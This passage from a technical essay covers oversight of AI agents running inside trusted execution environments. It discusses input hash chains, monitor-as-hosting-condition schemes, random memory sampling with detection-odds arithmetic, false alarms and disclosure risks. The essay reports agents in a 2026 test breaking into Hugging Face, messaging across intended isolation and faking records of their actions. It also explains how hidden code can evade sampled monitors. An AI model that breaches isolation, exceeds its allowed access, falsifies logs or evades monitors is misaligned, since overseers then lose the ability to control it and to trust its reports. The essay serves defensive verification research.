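On SEV-SNP, the code that calculates the hash chain runs at VMPL0, where the protected application and the guest's operating system cannot access it. This code hashes each input before the application receives it, so an input that takes over the application has already been recorded. The verifier calculates the same chain from the inputs it knows about. Any extra, missing, altered or reordered input produces a different final value.

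Such a record would have helped with the translation enclave in which the supplier had hidden an agent. If the enclave had used EXIA, the publisher could have calculated the expected digest from its own documents and the official vocabulary updates. Instructions for another job sent over the vocabulary connection would have made the enclave's digest differ from the expected one.

This works only when the verifier knows every input, so Huang and colleagues restrict EXIA to cases such as training on a public dataset, or a service whose only user does the checking. An agent that browses the web or answers email takes in material that nobody has listed in advance. But they allow the verifier to calculate the digest anywhere that can record the inputs, so an auditor could record the agent's inputs as they arrive and use EXIA to confirm that the recording was complete. The auditor would then hold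 a copy of everything the agent had read, including customers' data.

A matching digest also doesn't show that the inputs were harmless. Huang and colleagues treat problems caused by legitimate inputs as reliability issues rather than security issues. That is reasonable for a database, which should do the same thing with any well-formed query. But a web page with instructions hidden in its text also counts as a legitimate input, and it can make an agent do a different task while the digest still matches.

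EXIA is unlikely to be too slow for practical use. Hashing took 1.51 milliseconds per 4-kilobyte page on SEV-SNP, so hashing would take less than 40 seconds a day for an agent that read 100 megabytes daily. On Penglai, a TEE for another type of processor, training a small language model took 0.47% longer with EXIA. There is less evidence about its security, since its developers tested it against two short vulnerable programs that they wrote themselves.

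Records that an agent can't alter were essential after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reconstructed events from a copy of the software repository the agents used as a message board and from about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning. Many transcripts had small gaps, and in about 7% of them agents had faked the record of some actions, though the fakes METR found were small tests. Some agents realised that they could edit the logs in their own containers but that these were not the authoritative copy. OpenAI's description of the test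 environment mentions containers and virtual machines but not a TEE, so we can only infer what an unreadable TEE would have hidden. The message board would probably have survived because it was on a shared server, but investigators might have had no transcripts to explain it unless OpenAI had built the TEE to send them out.

### Inspection as a condition of hosting

A host can't force open a customer's TEE, but it could refuse to run one unless its attestation shows that it contains a monitor both sides have agreed on. SGXLock already does this on a small scale, since its host blocks an enclave from running new code until a routine inside the enclave has checked it. Jin and colleagues similarly advise users to demand proof of a widely recommended guardrail. A hosting rule for whole CVMs is an extrapolation from these ideas. On SEV-SNP it might work as follows.

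1. The host and its customers agree on a monitor and publish its source code.
2. The customer builds a CVM with the monitor at VMPL0 and its own software at a lower level.
3. The host starts the CVM without a network connection and asks the monitor for an attestation report.
4. If the measurement and privilege level are right, the host connects the network. It disconnects the CVM if the monitor later stops responding.

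The customer's software can load after the measurement, as the private agent does in Proof-of-Guardrail, so the host never needs to see it. Attestation is also more dependable here than in the earlier decoy example, because the host owns the machine and the customer cannot attach a probe to steal its keys.

How much the rule revealed would depend on what the monitor sent out.

| Monitor's output | What the host could learn | What the customer gives up | What it would probably miss |
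|---|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no warning each minute | Whether something broke an agreed rule | Very little | Anything the rules don't cover |
| Names of running programs | That an undeclared program is running | Some details of its software | An agent doing other work inside a declared program |
| Type and destination of each tool call | What the agent does outside the TEE | Its suppliers and working patterns | A bad purpose behind an ordinary call |
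| Copies of memory | Potentially everything present at that moment | Its secrets and its users' data | Whatever had already left memory |

Customers would object that they rented a TEE to keep the host out, and that the host now wants to run code of its choosing there at the highest privilege level. Publishing the monitor's code partly answers this objection, because customers can confirm that it sends only what they agreed to. Giving its reports a fixed format limits how much can leak if customers overlook something. A monitor that sends one bit a minute can leak at most 1,440 bits a day, which is too little for a customer list but enough for five 256-bit encryption keys. This limit holds only if the monitor reports on a fixed schedule, since irregular timing can also carry information. The customer could also have the monitor report to an independent auditor, who would tell the host only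 about violations. As with 00SEVen, a flaw in the monitor would still endanger the whole CVM.

Publishing the code creates the problem that Jin and colleagues identified, because an owner with something to hide could privately test ways to evade the monitor. The host could keep the detection rules secret and load them after launch, but then customers couldn't tell whether the rules were written to detect abuse or to find trade secrets. Customers might accept secret rules if the output were limited to one bit a minute, since even a harmful rule could reveal very little, but they would have good reason to refuse if the output included copies of memory.

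A company that wanted to run an undeclared agent could also avoid the rule by moving to a host without it or buying its own servers, so a provider that adopted the rule alone would mostly inspect customers who had little to hide.

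## Random sampling of memory: detection odds, pauses and disclosure

If a host and its customers agreed on a monitor that copies memory, they would still have to decide how often it should copy. Constant copying would leave the program little time to run and would expose everything it handled. Copying at random moments interrupts the program less and exposes less, but it misses some of what happens between copies.

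### Shavit's proposal for checking AI training

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a sampling scheme for a related problem, in which a government wants to check that nobody has secretly trained an AI model in breach of an agreed rule, such as a limit on total computation. (Chinchilla is a large language model from 2022.) Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps. Developers spread a large model over many chips, so each chip holds a share of the weights.

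1. At random moments, firmware freezes a chip briefly and copies its share of the weights to the developer's own storage. The firmware also hashes the copy and keeps the hash where only firmware can write.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with its settings, its data in order, and periodic copies of the whole model.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register of owners. They check each chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
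4. For each hash, the developer names the training run it came from and hands over a hashed version of the transcript.
5. A computer that both sides trust, with no outside connection, repeats a few segments of the training. If the results come close enough to the recorded weights, it reports a pass. It can then check the transcript against the rule.

The moments have to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot.

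Inspectors see serial numbers, hashes, the condition of the chips, the pass or fail result and perhaps a few summary figures, but not the weights or the training data, so they have to trust the firmware, the chipmaker that signs it, the register of chips and the shared computer. Shavit doesn't rely on attestation alone, because an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat it. Most such attacks damage the chip, so inspectors can look for the damage afterwards.

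The transcript check is the least certain part. In 2023 nobody had a proven way to tell a genuine transcript from a well-made fake, and researchers had already fooled an earlier method. Shavit suggests that inspectors keep some of their tests secret so that cheaters can't be sure of passing.

Catching very large runs takes a manageable number of inspections. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips and uses about 3,800 of them for 30 days on a forbidden run of roughly 10^25 operations. If each chip takes a snapshot once every ten days on average, inspectors who examine 771 chips a year, or about 63 every 30 days, have a 90% chance of catching the run. Shavit estimates that covering 10 million faster chips worldwide would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

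### The odds of at least one detection

The same calculation applies to looks inside a TEE. If one look detects the activity with probability q, it misses with probability 1 − q. If n looks are independent, they all miss with probability (1 − q)^n, so the probability of at least one detection is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

In Shavit's example, 3.8% of chips took part in the run, and each had a 95% chance of taking a snapshot during those 30 days. Multiplying the two gives a q of 3.6%, so 63 samples have just over a 90% chance of detecting the run.

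For a TEE, three factors determine q:

q = t × c × r,

where t is the share of time the activity is present, c is the chance that its traces lie in the pages the inspector reads, and r is the chance that the analysis recognises them.

Suppose an undeclared agent is active 10% of the time, the inspector reads every page, and the analysis recognises the agent half the time. Then q is 0.10 × 1 × 0.50, or 5%. To find how many looks give a 95% chance of detection, set the formula equal to 0.95 and solve for n:

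n = log(0.05) / log(1 − q).

This gives 58.4, so the inspector needs 59 looks. If each look covers only a quarter of the pages, and the agent's traces fit on one page, q falls to 1.25% and the inspector needs 239 looks.

Zhou and colleagues calculated that SMILE could read a 29-megabyte enclave with pauses totalling 588 milliseconds. The table uses this enclave to estimate how long random sampling would pause it. It also includes an agent that leaves traces on ten pages, any one of which would be enough to recognise it.

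| What each look reads | Where the traces are | q | Looks for 95% | Pauses per look | Total pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every page | Anywhere | 5% | 59 | 588 ms | 35 s |
| A random quarter | One page | 1.25% | 239 | 147 ms | 35 s |
| A random quarter | Ten pages | 4.7% | 62 | 147 ms | 9 s |

The first two plans require the same amount of reading because the inspector reads as many pages in four checks of a quarter of memory as in one full check. Partial checks are more efficient when the traces are scattered. If ten pages contain traces, a random quarter of memory will include at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.75^10, or 94%, so the inspector is nearly as likely to find a trace as with a full check while reading only a quarter of the pages.

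Thirty-five seconds of pauses over a month would bother few users, although SMILE stops the whole machine, not just the enclave. Pauses are longer for larger programs. TETD's monitoring agent took about 3.1 seconds to copy 2 gigabytes, so copying a CVM of that size 59 times would pause it for about three minutes in total. With SMILE, inspecting an 8-gigabyte enclave 59 times would stop the machine for nearly three hours.

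### When the looks are not independent

The formula overstates the odds of detection if the looks are not independent. Fifty-nine looks within the same minute are little more likely to find the agent than one look, because the agent is probably active during all of them or none. Fifty-nine looks at noon will never find an agent that works only at night. Shavit's snapshots follow a Poisson process, so they arrive at a steady average rate, but the time since the last one doesn't help predict when the next will come.

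A randomly timed look fails if hostile code detects it early enough to hide. Suppose the code does so for a random nine in ten looks. Then q drops from 5% to 0.5%, and the probability that 59 looks find the agent is 26%. The inspector would need 598 looks to bring it back to 95%. If the code detects every look in time, q is zero, and so is the probability of finding the agent with any number of looks.

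A colluding host is more like the second case, because a host willing to warn the code once would presumably do it every time. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the host is colluding. Fifty-nine looks then give a 0.9 × 95%, or about 86%, chance of detection. No number of looks can raise that above 90%, because more looks reduce only the chance of missing the code through bad luck, not the auditor's doubt about the host.

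The same problem affects recognition, and may be more common there. The example assumed that the analysis had an independent 50% chance of recognising the agent at every look. In reality, it may always recognise half of all undeclared agents and never recognise the other half, because the signs that reveal an agent depend on how its developer built it. The average q is still 5%, but 59 looks now succeed just under 50% of the time, and further looks add almost nothing. An inspector who quotes 95% therefore needs evidence that the analysis works on the kind of agent in question.

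In Shavit's proposal, the chip's own firmware sets the time of each snapshot, so the developer can't be warned by a request passing through systems they control. Shavit also considered having a central server order snapshots, which would require fewer of them, but the developer could then swap the weights before the signal reached the chip. A monitoring agent inside a CVM could also choose random times itself. On SEV-SNP, this would remove the incoming message but only partly solve the problem, because the hypervisor still controls when the monitoring agent runs.

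### Why a brief agent is harder to catch than a training run

A developer can't easily escape Shavit's sampling by rearranging a large training run, because detection depends mainly on total chip time, and a large run needs a lot of it. Spreading the run over more chips for less time makes detection more likely, while using fewer chips for longer lowers the probability by less than 5%.

An AI agent's undeclared job may need only one chip for ten minutes. With one snapshot every ten days, the chance of taking one during the job is about 1 in 1,440, and inspectors would also have to pick the right chip out of 100,000. Even then, they might learn nothing, because the agent would probably use the same model as the declared service and the snapshot would show the expected weights. To learn what the agent was doing, inspectors would need its prompts and its working record. Shavit excludes small-scale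 training and the use of copied models from the proposal, partly because policing them would mean monitoring people's personal computers.

Looking more often at one suspected TEE would improve the odds of detection. To have a 95% chance of looking at least once in a given ten minutes, the inspector must look every 200 seconds on average. For the 29-megabyte enclave, the pauses would total about four minutes a day. For the 8-gigabyte one, each look would take nearly three minutes, so the machine would be stopped most of the time.

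Inspecting memory after a job has ended may still turn up evidence if the program left old data there. This is less likely on a GPU that uses NVIDIA's confidential mode. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of that mode, describes how the driver has the GPU overwrite memory when that memory is freed. The overwriting protects a customer's data from whoever uses the memory next, but it also erases an agent's traces.

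### What later proposals changed

Proposals since 2023 have kept random sampling but rely on it less. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six separate ways to verify an agreement, any of which could in principle work alone. One uses security features in the AI chips, as Shavit does. Two use added devices that record traffic between chips or measure things like power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies.

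The chip-based method would cover every job instead of taking occasional snapshots. Each chip would sign a certificate for each job, stating which code, model and data it had used, and would keep a secure count so that nobody could delete a certificate unnoticed. But Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for this. Replacing them would be expensive, since 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Some of the added devices would avoid this cost because inspectors could fit them to existing machines.

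Sampling is still essential for the devices that record traffic. One of them could fill a 1-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it would keep only random samples, which a trusted computer would compare with the declared work. If the traffic is encrypted, as it may be when the chips run in confidential mode, the developer also has to share the keys. Baker and colleagues designed their plan for work that occupies thousands of chips for months and deliberately excluded smaller activities, so their plan, like Shavit's, does not cover a single hidden agent.

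An outside sensor can also monitor continuously, which closes the gaps between samples. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 GPU and trained a detector only on the declared work (answering prompts and sitting idle), so that anything different would raise an alarm. In a day's recording, the detector caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, including some that lasted only 5 seconds, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

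Those results depend on an honest recording of the declared work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the recording that set the alarm threshold, the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no warning of the fault. Kimpson also used a small model on a single GPU and didn't test the detector against an operator who adjusted the disguise to beat it. An undeclared agent that shared the declared model would be harder to spot than training, for the same reason as with Rahman and Tajdari's monitor.

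Other papers are more cautious about power readings. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) concludes that power readings limit hidden work "only weakly" on their own. Even when the inspector knew the number format of the declared work, the readings left room for at least 0.41 machines' worth of hidden computation. With much more information and some restrictive assumptions, that figure fell to 0.059. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for the rhythm of training in a whole building's power use, but it tests this on simulated data and notes that a suitable battery could smooth the rhythm away.

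### False alarms across many TEEs

Continuous watching also multiplies false alarms. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but if that rate were typical, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day.

Random memory sampling has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a cloud has 10,000 TEEs, 10 of them hostile. The inspector's whole series of samples detects a hostile TEE with 95% probability and wrongly flags an honest one with 1% probability.

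| | TEEs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 10 | 9.5 |
| Honest | 9,990 | 99.9 |
| Total | 10,000 | 109.4 |

Only about 9 in every 100 flagged TEEs are hostile, so an alert is a reason to investigate but isn't enough to accuse anyone. The alerts still help the inspector by narrowing the suspects from 10,000 to 109.

The 1% is also harder to achieve than it sounds, because it covers all 59 looks together. If each look had a 1% chance of a false alarm, independent of the others, an honest TEE would receive at least one with probability

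1 − 0.99^59,

or 45%, and the inspector would flag about 4,500 honest TEEs. To keep the overall rate at 1%, each look must go wrong only about once in 5,900 times. The inspector could instead require two or three alerts before acting, which would cut false alarms sharply but would need more looks to keep the detection rate at 95%.

A second, different test with the same error rates would leave about nine hostile TEEs and one honest one under suspicion, if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. But the mistakes may well be related, because an honest customer whose agent writes and runs its own scripts could look suspicious to both tests.

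### What a snapshot discloses

The most obvious secrets in a snapshot are keys, prompts and model weights. An inspector with the right key could impersonate the service or read its customers' files. Prompts may contain medical questions or legal advice. The weights may be the most valuable thing the company owns, and a full copy would let others run the model.

Repeated snapshots increase disclosure. Under the detection formula, a customer's record that is in memory 5% of the time has a 95% chance of appearing in at least one of 59 full snapshots. That is the same chance as for the hostile agent, but the record is exposed even if the inspector doesn't recognise it. The owner can limit the damage by changing keys after each snapshot, but this doesn't help with information that can't be changed, such as a customer's medical history.

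The monitor could keep the contents private and give the inspector only a hash of each page. This works well for program code and finished models, because the inspector can calculate the expected hash in advance. As with attestation, it doesn't help with working memory, which changes constantly. Hashes also have to match exactly, and retraining on real hardware never gives exactly the same numbers twice, so Shavit's trusted computer has to handle the actual weights. A hash can also reveal what it covers. An inspector who knew everything on a page except a four-digit code could find the code by hashing the page with each of the 10,000 possibilities.

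A hash can still be useful for contents that the inspector can't predict, because it commits the owner to them. The owner stores the snapshot and the inspector stores the hash, and the snapshot is opened only if there is a reason to. If the inspector later demands the original, the owner can't substitute a cleaned-up copy. This delays disclosure and may avoid it, but any hidden activity in the snapshot goes undetected until someone opens it, and an owner with something to hide could claim to have lost the file. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt.

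SMILE encrypts its results to the owner, so an owner who fears an intruder can use it without losing any privacy. But a host or an auditor gets no evidence against an owner who won't share the results.

A checker program can examine the full snapshot in a protected place and report only whether the snapshot passed. Shavit's trusted computer does this for training transcripts. Baker and colleagues suggest that the checker could run in a TEE, which would also let inspectors keep their tests secret, but they expect that determined attackers could break into current TEEs. If each inspection returns a single bit, 59 inspections can reveal at most 59 bits, too few to expose a typical 256-bit key.

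The inspector can no longer see why a TEE failed. In the hypothetical cloud, the inspector would have 109 failures and could not tell which nine or ten were real without opening some of the snapshots. Combining a verdict with stored hashes would at least confine that disclosure to the TEEs that failed, so the inspector would open the memory of about 100 honest owners instead of 9,990.

Seeing verdicts can also help an operator evade the checker. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that if AI workloads are scanned automatically, an operator could keep altering a forbidden workload until the scanner accepted it. Sending verdicts only to the inspector would make this harder.

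A fixed set of rules may not recognise an agent's undeclared job, because doing so often requires reading text and judging its purpose. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that an AI agent could one day represent the inspector and share only its main conclusion. It might judge purpose better than fixed rules, but the snapshot would contain text written by the suspect, possibly including instructions meant to mislead the inspector's AI.

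A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the data that went into it. In principle, the owner could run the checker privately and prove that the snapshot passed, so nobody would need a shared trusted computer. Shavit judged in 2023 that these proofs were far too slow for retraining a large model, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) still examines where their computational overhead arises and which hardware could reduce it. Searching a snapshot for a fixed pattern takes much less computation than retraining, so proofs of such searches might become practical sooner. But a proof would show only that the checker had run correctly on the data behind a particular hash. The inspector would still have to trust whatever copied the memory and made the hash.
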